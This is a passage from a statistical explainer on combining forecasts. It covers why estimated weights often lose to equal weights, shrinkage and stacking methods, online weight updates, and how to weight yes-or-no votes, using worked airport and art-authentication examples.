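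The method also works when different groups of sources share different pieces of evidence. Each source in turn states how far it expects the truth to lie from the sum of the earlier answers. Suppose the shared signal is 3, two sources have private signals of 1 and −2, and the truth is the sum of all three, 2. The first source answers 4. The second expects the truth to be 1 and the first answer to be 3, so it answers −2. The two answers add up to 2. With n sources, n such questions recover all the evidence. With only d questions, the best guarantee is d/n of the achievable improvement.

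These questions are much harder to answer than a request for a forecast. The second source must know what kind of evidence the first one has, and later sources must reason about what several others believe about one another. Frongillo and colleagues also examine the case where any number of questions can be asked, but each can involve only a limited number of sources and steps of such reasoning. For rules that add up weighted answers, the error then disappears in large groups only if that limit grows faster than the square root of the total number of sources.

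Their results also assume that the evidence consists of independent pieces that add up to the quantity, which is not generally true of probabilities.

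## Why do estimated weights so often lose to equal weights?

The worst-case rules are for people with no record of their sources' past errors. An airport that has kept such a record for its passenger forecasts can give the better forecasts more weight. Bates and Granger showed how in their 1969 paper, reprinted in Granger (2001), *The Combination of Forecasts*. They weighted two sets of airline passenger forecasts by their past errors and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

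Later researchers compared estimated weights with a plain average on new data, and the average repeatedly did as well or better. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reported this in a review citing over 200 publications, and in 2004 Stock and Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle. It is a puzzle because equal weights are one possible choice of weights, so estimated weights ought to do at least as well. Estimated weights do sometimes win. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the average.

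### The weights with the smallest error

Suppose the airport has two models, A and B, and neither is too high or too low on average. Their errors have variances σ_A² and σ_B² and a covariance of c = ρσ_Aσ_B, where ρ is the error correlation. If A gets weight w and B gets 1 − w, the error of the combined forecast has variance

V(w) = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B² + 2w(1 − w)c.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight for A:

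w* = (σ_B² − c)/(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2c).

If the errors are uncorrelated, each model's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. A positive correlation shifts weight towards the better model.

For m sources, the variances and covariances form a matrix Σ, and the best weights are

w* = Σ⁻¹**1**/(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. In words, each source's weight is its row sum in the inverse matrix, divided by the sum of all the entries. The error variance is then 1/(**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**). Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, show that this is never larger than the error variance of the best single source, provided that Σ is known.

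The table gives the results when A's error variance is 1 and B's is 1.5.

| Error correlation | Best weights for A and B | Error variance, best weights | Error variance, equal weights | Extra error from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.882 | 0.931 | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.35 and −0.35 | 0.965 | 1.176 | 22% |

At a correlation of 0.5, giving B far too much weight raises the airport's error variance by only 5.6%. At 0.9 the increase is serious, and the airport would do better to use A alone, with its error variance of 1, than to average the two.

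### When equal weights are exactly right

Equal weights are best when every row of Σ has the same sum. If one source's error has a higher covariance with the combined error than another's, moving a little weight from the first source to the second reduces the variance of the combined error. At the best weights, these covariances must therefore all be equal. Under equal weights, each covariance is the source's row sum divided by m, so the covariances are equal when the row sums are. Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

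With two sources, the condition only requires equal error variances, whatever the correlation. With more than two, it can hold even when the correlations differ. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give an example with four equally accurate sources, where each source has correlation *a* with two of the others and a different correlation, *b*, with the third. Each row of the covariance matrix then contains the same numbers in a different order, so equal weights are best.

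Equal weights can be optimal even when the sources are not equally accurate. Suppose three sources have error variances of 1, 1 and 1.5. The first two have a covariance of 0.75 with each other, and each has a covariance of 0.25 with the third. Every row of the covariance matrix sums to 2, so the optimal weight for each source is one third. The third source has the largest error variance, but its errors are less correlated with the others', which offsets the difference.

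### What it costs to estimate a weight

V(w) is a quadratic curve with its lowest point at w*, so it can be written as

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)²G,

where G = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2c is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights therefore add (0.5 − w*)²G to the lowest possible error variance. A weight estimated from past data adds var(ŵ)G, if it is right on average and independent of the new forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues make this second term the core of their explanation: the textbook formula treats weights as fixed numbers, while real weights are uncertain.

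Equal weights do better if the standard error of the estimated weight is larger than the distance between the best weight and one half. At a correlation of 0.5, that distance is 0.20.

A regression gives the standard error of the estimated weight. B's error equals w* times the difference between the two errors, plus the error of the best combination. So w* is the slope when B's past errors are regressed on those differences, and the variance of its estimate after T outcomes is about V(w*)/(TG). Multiplying by G gives the added error variance, V(w*)/T, so estimating one weight raises the error variance by a fraction of about 1/T. With m sources there are m − 1 weights to estimate, and the increase is about (m − 1)/T.

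For the airport, estimated and equal weights perform equally well when the extra error from estimating the weights, 1/T, matches the extra error from using equal weights. At a correlation of 0.5, equal weights add 5.6% to the error, and 1/T falls to that level at about 18 outcomes. At a correlation of 0.9, they add 22%, and 1/T reaches that level at about 5 outcomes. With 18 outcomes, a typical 95% interval for A's weight runs from 0.31 to 1.08, so the airport could hardly tell whether A should get a third of the weight or all of it. If the forecasts are quarterly, collecting 18 outcomes takes four and a half years.

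Elliott and Liao describe (m − 1)/T as the best case for estimation, and it understates the added error when records are short. If the errors are normally distributed and independent over time, the exact figure is (m − 1)/(T − m), which moves the two break-even points to about 20 and 7. The added error also rises quickly with the number of sources. With ten sources and 40 outcomes, it is 23% by the approximation and 30% by the exact formula.

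Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, also attribute the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights, based on a small simulation and a second look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. In their clearest case, equal weights are the best weights, so estimation can only make the forecast worse. They add that the gain from averaging in Stock and Watson's example was too small to matter in practice. On this view, estimated weights usually lose by a small margin.

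Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore covariances and weight each source by 1 divided by its mean squared error. For the airport, this gives weights of about 0.60 and 0.40 at any correlation. If the correlation is 0.5, the mean squared error with these weights is only 1.3% higher than with the best ones, and the weights' standard error is half as large as under the full formula. They start to beat equal weights after about 6 outcomes, compared with 18 for the full formula. At a correlation of 0.9, the mean squared error is 17% higher than with the best weights, so most of the possible gain over equal weights is lost.

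Claeskens and colleagues also point out a problem with using the same data to produce both the forecasts and the weights. If model A's weight tends to be high when its forecast is above model B's, the combined forecast is too high on average, even though neither model's forecast is.

### Negative weights

A weight of −0.35 looks like a mistake, but it has a logic. With weights of 1.35 and −0.35, the combined forecast is

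A + 0.35 × (A − B).

At a correlation of 0.9, B tends to err in the same direction as A and by about 10% more. If A forecasts 100,000 passengers and B forecasts 104,000, both are probably too high. The airport should use the gap between them to correct for the error they share, and forecast about 98,600, which is below both.

Claeskens and colleagues note that, for two sources, a weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger. That threshold is 0.82 here. Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001) reports that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly, so negative weights will often occur when sources differ in accuracy.

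Learned weights are fragile because they depend on the exact pattern of the errors. Even if the airport has learned the weights 1.35 and −0.35 perfectly, they may no longer be the best weights once that pattern changes.

| What happens next | Error variance with weights 1.35 and −0.35 | Equal weights | A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.96 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| The correlation falls to 0.7 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
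| The correlation falls to 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| A and B swap error variances | 1.81 | 1.18 | 1.50 |

If the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the 18% advantage over equal weights becomes a 13% disadvantage. B's error no longer tracks A's closely, so subtracting B mostly adds its own noise. If the two models swap error variances, the combination is worse than either of them. An average with weights between 0 and 1 never has a higher error variance than the worse model.

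A change in conditions therefore does the most damage in the same case where equal averaging loses the most accuracy and a handful of outcomes seems enough to justify estimating weights.

### How much better weights could gain

Estimation error can explain why estimated weights often lose to equal weights only if even the best weights would do only slightly better than equal weights. If the best weights cut the error in half, estimated weights would still win even if having to estimate them raised the error by 5%.

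One reason the gains are small is that much of the error comes from events neither model can foresee. Suppose strikes and storms add 4 to both models' error variances and to their covariance. Since the weights sum to one, this shared error passes into the combined forecast in full whatever the weights are. If the rest of the models' errors keep their original correlation of 0.5, the best weights remain 0.70 and 0.30. But equal weights now give an error variance only 1.0% higher than the best weights do, instead of 5.6%, and the break-even point rises from 18 outcomes to about 100.

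Elliott's *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (2011) proves this for any number of sources and illustrates it with a simulation in which one of three sources is much better than the others. The best weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The simulation first estimates the weights from 40 outcomes, then updates them over the next 40.

| Standard deviation of the unforeseeable part | Extra error from equal weights | Runs in which a test rejects equal weights |
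|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 85% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 56% |
| 4 | −0.4% | 36% |
| 7 | −2.5% | 18% |

The estimated weight of the best source averaged about 0.75 in every row. In the fourth row, equal weights forecast slightly better than estimated weights, even though more than a third of the runs produced statistically significant evidence that the weights should differ. Someone who found such evidence in real data could be right that the weights should differ and still get worse forecasts by using estimated weights.

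Elliott and Liao measured the gains from estimated weights using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions for the US economy every quarter since 1968. They compared estimated weights with averaging in all 6,648 groups of three people who had forecast real GDP for more than 40 of the same quarters. Estimated weights necessarily did at least as well on the data used to fit them. On new data, averaging did better in about half the groups. The groups overlap heavily, since one person can belong to hundreds of them, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate trials would be.

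Data from the same survey may explain why the gains are small. Elliott and Liao used a simple statistical model of GDP to remove the unforeseeable part of the forecast errors. The remaining errors of any two forecasters were positively correlated, usually strongly, and most had similar variances. In many applications, forecasts are similar in quality partly because people often drop the poor ones before combining the rest. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2019) count such screening among the causes of the puzzle, along with weighting formulas that don't suit the data.

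Elliott and Liao then asked how badly equal averaging could do among sources like these, assuming equal error variances, no negative correlations and best weights that are never negative. The worst case has two groups of sources. Errors in the first group are uncorrelated. Each source in the second group in effect reports the first group's average plus noise, and that noise is nearly the same for the whole second group. Since the second group adds only noise, the best weights ignore it and average the first group equally.

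So even where averaging all the sources is a poor choice, the solution is still to average fewer of them. Choosing which ones to drop also takes data, but there are far fewer possible subsets than sets of weights. Elliott and Liao also doubt that extreme versions of this case are common, because a forecaster who noticed that most of the sources were near copies would probably remove them anyway.

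Their simulations compare the methods when 100 outcomes are available for estimating the weights. The figures are mean squared errors, each of which includes 1 from variation that nobody could predict.

| Simulated sources | Best possible weights | Estimated weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, of which three should be dropped | 1.500 | 1.563 | 1.655 |
| Five, of which one should be dropped | 1.250 | 1.301 | 1.278 |
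| Seven, random correlations, best weights not negative | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 |
| Seven, random correlations, best weights may be negative | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 |

With random correlations and no negative weights, equal weights are within 2% of the best possible result, while estimating six weights worsens the result by more than 6%. Estimated weights do clearly better when most sources are redundant or when the best weights may be negative. The case for equal weights therefore depends heavily on ruling out negative weights. A forecaster with a long record, stable conditions and highly correlated sources of unequal quality has good reason to estimate the weights.

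Adding more sources doesn't help estimated weights beat equal weights. If no single pattern of shared error grows with the size of the group, both equal weights and the best possible weights average away nearly all the individual noise in a large group. The best weights then offer little improvement over equal ones, while the number of weights to estimate keeps rising. Elliott and Liao see this as support for the use of simple means by Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts.

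### Weights that go out of date

The break-even calculation assumes that the best weights stay the same. If they drift, a long record estimates their past average, which may not suit the next forecast. Clemen and Winkler (1986) note that more data should steady the weights only if the process behind the errors is stable, and that a shorter record may otherwise be preferable. But estimating weights from a shorter record adds more error. If the airport uses only the last 20 of its 80 quarters, the error added by estimating one weight rises from about 1% to 5%.

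Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, considered this instability an important reason why estimated weights do poorly. It is hard to distinguish from estimation error, since weights estimated from 20 outcomes would vary a lot even if the best weights never changed. Elliott observed in 2011 that few studies had reported tests rejecting stable weights.

*Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) cites Timmermann's argument that changing conditions make weights unstable but are also a reason to combine forecasts in the first place. If one model were reliably best, the airport would use it alone. The paper also discusses delay. A forecast made a year ahead can't affect the weights until a year later, so they always reflect how the sources performed some time ago.

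Estimated weights may lose partly because the forecasts have persistent errors, not only because the weights are poorly estimated. When conditions change, a combined forecast can be too low for several periods in a row. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) uses past errors to correct the combined forecast, and recommends a coefficient of around 0.5 as a starting point for the plain average. If last quarter's average was 2,000 passengers too low, the airport would add about 1,000 to this quarter's. This kind of correction made previously poor optimal-weight forecasts competitive. That suggests persistent errors contributed to their poor results, at least in the economic series studied, though it doesn't measure the remaining estimation error.

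### Uncertainty in the models themselves

So far, the forecasts have been treated as fixed and only the weights as uncertain. But statistical models usually have their own parameters, which are estimated before the weights are chosen. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (Zischke, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that in large samples, nearly all the random variation in a combination's performance comes from estimating those parameters.

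Small errors in the weights affect the combination's expected loss less than small errors in the models' parameters do. The best weights minimize that loss, so it is nearly flat around them, and an error of 0.1 in a weight changes it by an amount proportional to 0.1², or 0.01. Each model's parameters were fitted to make that model perform well alone, so the combination's loss is generally not flat around them, and an error of 0.1 in a parameter changes it by an amount proportional to 0.1.

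Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that this uncertainty hides real differences between weightings. In one simulation, the best weights for two models were 0.25 and 0.75, and a standard test compared estimates of these weights with equal weights. At every sample size below 1,000, the test detected the disadvantage of equal weights less than half the time, for both squared error and the log score. A researcher with 200 observations would usually report no significant difference, and the study would be counted as evidence for the puzzle.

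To fix this, they fit the models and the weights together, choosing all the parameters to improve the combined forecast. They tried this with two models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, using a log score, where higher is better here.

| Method | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Models fitted first, equal weights | 3.3481 |
| Models fitted first, then weights | 3.3459 |
| Models and weights fitted together | 3.3596 |

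The joint fit was significantly better than both alternatives, but separately estimated weights were not significantly better than equal ones. Joint fitting is useful to someone who can refit the models. The airport can't refit a human expert or a forecast it buys from another company, so the puzzle remains for those sources.

The results of Claeskens and colleagues and of Zischke and colleagues are compatible, although the latter present theirs as contrary. The loss from estimating a weight shrinks in proportion to 1/T, while the random variation from the models shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so the variation is larger in a long record. In a record of 20 outcomes, a loss of 5% per weight is still enough to determine which method does better. Estimating weights also makes results worse on average, whereas the variation from the models can favour either method. Estimation error therefore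 explains why estimated weights often do worse than equal weights, and Frazier and colleagues explain why studies so rarely find them significantly better.

Chan and Pauwels add that the measured error is uncertain. They generated data from a known process and compared its ideal forecast with the average of two cruder models. When they compared only five forecasts, the average appeared to beat the ideal forecast more than 40% of the time, although fewer than 4% of the comparisons were statistically significant. Noise like this pushes the number of wins towards an even split, so a single short study is weak evidence, but the noise doesn't explain why equal weights win repeatedly.

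### From quantities to probabilities

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a probability forecast, so everything derived from V(w) applies to the linear pool. The sources' Brier scores replace the variances, and the average products of each pair's errors replace the covariances.

This works for Ada and Ben, the rain forecasters. Their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.15, and because Ben knows everything Ada knows, the average product of their errors is also 0.15. The formula correctly gives Ben a weight of (0.21 − 0.15)/(0.21 + 0.15 − 0.30) = 1. Equal weights score 0.165, which is 10% worse than Ben alone, so the town would need a record of about 10 days before an estimated weight did better than equal weights.

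Errors in probability reports are highly correlated even when the sources share no evidence. Suppose Emil, who examines the canvas, is right about only 70% of paintings and so reports 0.7 or 0.3, while Dora is still right about 80%. Their mistakes are independent given the answer, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.73. Both reports are below 1 when a painting is genuine and above 0 when it is a forgery, so their errors always have the same sign. This shared error, like the storms and strikes at the airport, keeps the gains from better weights small. The error correlation therefore can't replace r, the correlation given the answer, in the formula for adding up evidence.

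The best linear pool gives Dora a weight of 0.75 and has a Brier score of 0.154. Equal weights score 0.160, which is 4.0% worse, so the break-even point is about 25 paintings. Neither comes close to the best possible combination, which scores 0.143. Because the mistakes are independent, that combination is again the log-odds pool with equal relative weights and a strength of 2.

So Emil, the less accurate specialist, does not need a lower weight on the log-odds scale. His reports are calibrated, and he has already allowed for his weaker evidence by saying 0.7 instead of 0.8. In this example, learning unequal weights for the linear pool gains 0.006, while learning the strength of an equally weighted log-odds pool gains 0.017. Each requires fitting one number. The relative weights would matter if Emil exaggerated or relied on some of Dora's evidence.

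Not all of this applies to probabilities. Negative weights can produce impossible values; for example, 1.35 × 0.95 − 0.35 × 0.60 = 1.07. A linear pool excludes negative weights by definition, which also removes the largest gains that estimated weights can offer. The estimation penalty of (m − 1)/T is only approximate, because errors on yes-or-no questions vary more when the probability is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. If many of the questions depend on the same event, such as one election, T should be closer to the number of separate events than to the number of questions.

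If the combined forecasts are close to calibrated, estimation error lowers the expected log score by roughly 1/(2T) for each fitted number, where T is the number of cases used for fitting. In Lichtendahl and colleagues' loan data, fitting weights for three models improved the linear pool's log score by 0.0017. Estimating the two free weights lowers the score by about 1/T, so a gain of that size would offset the loss after about 600 loans, a tiny fraction of those in the dataset. With the 69 geopolitical questions, estimating the weights would have lost about eight times as much as leaving them equal, if the possible gain had been the same size.

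## How can weights be learned from few answers, or from none?

With 18 past outcomes, the airport could not tell whether model A should get a third of the weight or all of it. It can still use those outcomes if it limits how much they change the weights.

### Non-negative and shrunken weights

The simplest limit rules out negative weights. With two sources, the airport calculates the usual estimate of the weight, then raises it to 0 if it is negative or lowers it to 1 if it is above 1. With more sources, a program finds the weights that give the smallest squared error on past data, among those that are non-negative and sum to one. A source gets no weight if its error's covariance with the combined error exceeds the variance of the combined error, because adding a little of that source would make the forecast worse. At an error correlation of 0.9, B's covariance with A is 1.10 and A's variance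 is 1, so A gets all the weight. Using A alone keeps most of the gain that the best unrestricted weights offer over equal ones. Wang and colleagues cite studies from 1992 in which non-negative weights were at least as accurate and robust as the simple average, and better than other regression weights.

This limit does little at a correlation of 0.5, where most estimates of A's weight are between 0 and 1 anyway. Shrinkage helps more there. It moves every estimated weight ŵᵢ part of the way towards equality:

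wᵢ = 1/m + k(ŵᵢ − 1/m).

Setting k = 0 gives equal weights, and setting k = 1 keeps the original estimates. If the airport estimates A's weight at 0.80 and sets k to 0.5, it uses a weight of 0.65.

The best k balances two errors. Let d be the distance between A's best weight and one half, and v the variance of the estimate. The expected squared distance from the best weight is (1 − k)²d² + k²v, which is smallest at k = d²/(d² + v). Since v shrinks in proportion to 1/T and equals d² at the break-even number of outcomes T₀, this simplifies to

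k = T/(T + T₀).

For the airport, T₀ is about 18. With that many outcomes, weights halfway between the equal and the estimated ones raise the error variance 2.8% above its minimum, half the increase from using either set alone. The airport doesn't know T₀, which depends on the best weights, but a rough guess is enough. A guess three times too high or too low still raises the variance only 3.5% above its minimum.

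Clemen and Winkler's Bayesian method, which Wang and colleagues describe, applies the same idea to the error covariances. It blends the estimated covariance matrix with a prior guess, and the forecaster chooses how many past outcomes the guess counts for.

### Dropping sources and averaging the rest

The airport could also use its record only to decide which sources to keep. Suppose an equal average of m sources has error variance V, and a further source has error variance u and covariance c with the average's error. Working out the variance of the new average shows that adding the source helps if

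u + 2mc < (2m + 1)V.

For A and B, this means 1.5 + 2c < 3, so B is worth including if the error correlation is below 0.61. If the errors were uncorrelated, B could have almost three times A's error variance and still improve the average. Errors in estimating u and c often make no difference, because they change the decision only if they put a source on the wrong side of the threshold.

Wang and colleagues describe a method by Diebold and Shin that sets some weights to zero and then shrinks the rest towards equality. The first step uses the LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Aiolfi and Timmermann instead group sources by past performance, average within each group and estimate one weight per group. For thirty sources in three groups, this reduces the number of free weights from 29 to two.

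### Stacking

For yes-or-no questions, a forecaster can learn the weights and the strength together with a logistic regression of past outcomes on the sources' log odds:

combined log odds = a + β₁L₁ + … + βₘLₘ.

This is the earlier regression on the average log odds, but with a separate coefficient βᵢ for each source. The coefficients add up to the strength s, and each source's relative weight is βᵢ/s.

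If the sources are models trained on the same past cases, their forecasts for those cases look better than they should, and the most overfitted model looks best. Stacking, which David Wolpert proposed in 1992, avoids this with cross-validation:

1. Split the past cases into, say, five parts.
2. Train every model on four parts and record its forecasts for the fifth. Repeat until each case has forecasts from models that never saw it.
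3. Fit the logistic regression to these forecasts and the known outcomes.
4. Retrain the models on all the cases, and combine their new forecasts with the fitted coefficients.

Human forecasts made before the outcome was known don't need the cross-validation.

Stacking can correct double counting. Suppose the auction house hires a third specialist, Fay, who secretly copies Dora. When Dora and Fay report 0.8 and Emil reports 0.2, naive Bayes adds up the evidence and gets 0.80. The right answer is 0.50, because Fay adds no information and Dora's and Emil's reports cancel out. A logistic regression on enough past paintings gives Emil a coefficient of 1, and gives Dora and Fay coefficients that add up to 1. The data don't determine how to divide that 1 between Dora and Fay, but a small penalty on squared coefficients splits it evenly.

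Naive Bayes needs fewer examples than logistic regression because it estimates each source's likelihood ratio separately. In 2001 Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared the two methods as classifiers. They showed that with unlimited examples, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. But the number of examples logistic regression needs to approach its lowest error rate grows in proportion to the number of features, while the number naive Bayes needs to approach its own can grow with only the logarithm of the number of features. Naive Bayes can therefore do better on a small dataset and worse on a large one. They compared only classification errors, so their result doesn't show that naive Bayes gives good probabilities when data are scarce.

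Stacking can fit too many numbers for the available answers, since each fitted number worsens the log score by roughly 1/(2T). With ten sources and T = 69 questions, fitting eleven numbers worsens the score by about 0.08, while keeping the weights equal and fitting only the strength and the intercept worsens it by about 0.014. A penalty reduces this loss for the full regression, but its effect depends on what it pulls the coefficients towards. Ordinary ridge regression pulls every coefficient towards zero, which also lowers the strength and moves forecasts towards the base rate. Penalizing only the differences between the coefficients pulls them towards equal weights and leaves the strength unpenalized.

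### Combining the record with today's forecasts

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards weights based on past accuracy instead of equal weights. They also reduce the weight of any source whose current forecast is far from the others. The simplest version of their method chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimize

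Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − hᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is a source's current forecast, x̄ is the mean forecast and hᵢ is the weight its record suggests. Past performance determines λ.

Suppose three sources forecast 100, 102 and 110, and their records suggest weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With λ = 0, the weights depend only on the current forecasts and are 0.18, 0.73 and 0.08. With λ = 20, the records also count, and the weights are 0.27, 0.41 and 0.32. The third source still loses weight because it disagrees with the others, but its good record limits the loss.

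Su and colleagues tested an average of six versions on forecasts of Walmart sales from the M5 competition. For each of 154 sales series, they used 28 days of forecasts from up to 50 of the leading teams. The methods learned from the first 21 days and combined forecasts for the last seven. The table shows errors relative to a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's sales, so lower is better.

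| Method | 5 teams | 15 teams | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.348 | 0.351 | 0.368 |
| Weights inversely proportional to error variance | 0.347 | 0.348 | 0.361 |
| Weights that assume one common error correlation | 0.351 | 0.343 | 0.352 |
| Average of teams that had improved the average before | 0.359 | 0.348 | 0.359 |
| Stacking with ridge regression | 0.430 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| Team with the best record | 0.381 | 0.397 | 0.387 |
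| Su and colleagues' method | 0.340 | 0.335 | 0.345 |

Their method had the lowest error for every number of teams, 2% to 6% below equal weights. Stacking did badly because it had to fit about as many coefficients as there were days, with no restriction on their signs or sum. The common-correlation weights, which Su and colleagues use as hᵢ, required far fewer estimates and did much better.

The second test used the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to 2025, which forecasters join and leave over time. Weights based only on past accuracy mostly did worse than equal weights. Su and colleagues' method reduced the average error by 4.1% for GDP growth, 5.7% for changes in unemployment and 2.5% for inflation, although the reduction for GDP growth was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

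Both tests concern quantities, and Su and colleagues leave yes-or-no questions to future work. For those questions, the combined probabilities might need extremizing, because the method keeps them within the range of the individual ones. The method could also give less weight to a source that disagrees because it has information the others lack. Su and colleagues acknowledge this risk and rely on past performance to offset it.

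### Updating the weights after every outcome

An auction house that soon learns the truth about each painting can adjust its weights one painting at a time. A standard rule, called exponential weights, starts from equal weights and reduces each source's weight according to its latest squared error:

new wᵢ = wᵢ exp(−η(pᵢ − y)²) / Σⱼ wⱼ exp(−η(pⱼ − y)²),

where y is the outcome and η is the step size. Suppose η is 0.5, Dora reports 0.8 and Emil reports 0.2. If the painting is genuine, their weights change from 0.50 each to 0.57 and 0.43.

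This rule comes with a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the sources or the outcomes. For η up to 0.5, the function exp(−η(p − y)²) is concave in p between 0 and 1. Its value at the weighted average forecast is therefore at least the weighted average of its values at the individual forecasts, which is the denominator in the update. Multiplying these inequalities over all questions gives

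exp(−η × combined total) ≥ (1/m) Σ exp(−η × source i's total) ≥ (1/m) exp(−η × best source's total),

where each total is a sum of squared errors. Taking logarithms with η = 0.5 gives

combined total ≤ best source's total + 2 ln m.

Regret is the total loss in excess of the best source's. For five sources, it is at most 3.2, or about 0.003 per question over 1,000 questions.

But matching the best source may not be good enough. Across 1,000 of Dora's and Emil's paintings, the guarantee allows a total squared error of up to about 161, while equal weights would give about 131.

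Exponential weights can lose most of the benefit of averaging. Dora and Emil disagree about some 320 of the 1,000 paintings, and each is right about half of those. By chance, one of them will typically end up about 18 correct answers ahead, and the rule then gives that specialist more than 99% of the weight. The combined forecast becomes little better than one specialist's. With the log score and η = 1, this kind of update is Bayes' rule for someone who believes that exactly one source has the right probabilities. That person has no reason to keep averaging once they think they know which source it is.

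A different update replaces the squared error in the exponent with 2(p − y)pᵢ, where p is the combined forecast. This rewards a source for moving the combined forecast in the right direction. If Dora had nearly all the weight, the combined forecast would be about 0.8 or 0.2 whenever she and Emil disagreed. Its error would be about four times as large when she was wrong as when she was right, so the updates would return weight to Emil.

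*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) reviews guarantees on regret, which is a method's total extra loss compared with the best fixed weights. For a linear pool, standard methods keep regret over T questions to order √T, and for losses such as squared error it can be of order log T. The same bounds apply to the extra loss compared with the plain average, because equal weights are one choice of fixed weights. The log T rate agrees with the estimation loss in the previous section, because a loss of 1/t on question t adds up to about ln T over T questions.

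Learning weights for a log-odds pool is harder, because a single forecast can worsen the log score without limit. Neyman and Roughgarden imagine an adversary who picks one of two sources that has at least half the weight and makes it give a probability of e^(−T) to something that then happens. The pool's log loss on that question is at least about T/2. If the other source is perfect from then on, the pool can never catch up with it.

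They therefore require calibrated sources, which rarely give a tiny probability to something that happens. An adversary may still choose how the sources' forecasts are related. Their algorithm keeps expected regret against the best fixed weights to the order of √T log T over T rounds. The same bound holds if no source understates a probability by more than a constant factor. The work is also a chapter of Neyman's thesis.

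The guarantee is for long records. With two sources, 100 questions and the step size used in the proof, Dora's weight would change by less than 0.03 even if the sources disagreed on every question and she won each time. The algorithm also keeps the sum of the weights at one, so the auction house would have to fit the strength separately.

### Weighting votes

Many sources give only a "yes" or "no". A calibrated source can express weak evidence with a probability such as 0.6, but a yes-or-no vote doesn't show how strong the evidence is, so its weight has to reflect the source's reliability.

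Suppose each voter is right with a known probability p, whichever answer is true, and the voters' mistakes are independent given the answer. A "yes" is then p/(1 − p) times as likely when the answer is "yes" as when it is "no". With a prior of 0.5, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of "yes" = Σ ± ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

with a plus for each "yes" vote and a minus for each "no". The best weight for a vote is therefore ln(p/(1 − p)). A voter who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker voters to outvote the stronger one. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. If all voters are equally accurate and better than chance, the best decision is the majority's.

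Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study the case where p has to be estimated. A voter who has been right on all of three test questions has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives an infinite weight. For short records, they suggest using the estimated accuracy minus one half as the weight, which is proportional to the right weight when p is near 0.5. A Bayesian who considers every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand would use ln((k + 1)/(n − k + 1)) for k correct answers out of n, which gives a weight of 1.39 for three out of three.

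### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Accuracy can sometimes be estimated without any known answers. If two voters with accuracies p and q make independent mistakes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Twice this rate minus one equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Three voters give three such products, enough to find all three accuracies.

Suppose voters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. The products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so voter 1 has an accuracy of 90%. The others have accuracies of 80% and 60%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement, so one has to assume that most voters are better than chance.)

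The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, extends this idea to any number of voters and lets each have different error rates for different true answers. The usual way to fit it is an algorithm called expectation maximization (EM):

1. Start with a provisional probability for each answer, such as the share of "yes" votes.
2. Estimate each voter's error rates as if those probabilities were correct.
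3. Recalculate the probability of each answer from the votes and the estimated error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

When voters make the same errors, the model overestimates their accuracy. Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time, but voters 1 and 2 have read the same memo and always agree. Each agrees with voter 3 on 52% of questions. The products are now 1, 0.04 and 0.04, which implies that voters 1 and 2 are right 100% of the time and voter 3 only 52%. The model then gives every answer from the first two a probability of 1, when the correct probability is 0.69 if voter 3 agrees and 0.50 otherwise.

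Later models relax some of these assumptions. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) describes two of them, GLAD and MACE. GLAD estimates each question's difficulty as well as each voter's ability. It allows for questions on which everyone is close to guessing, but not for questions on which most voters share a wrong belief. MACE assumes that voters either know the answer or respond at random.

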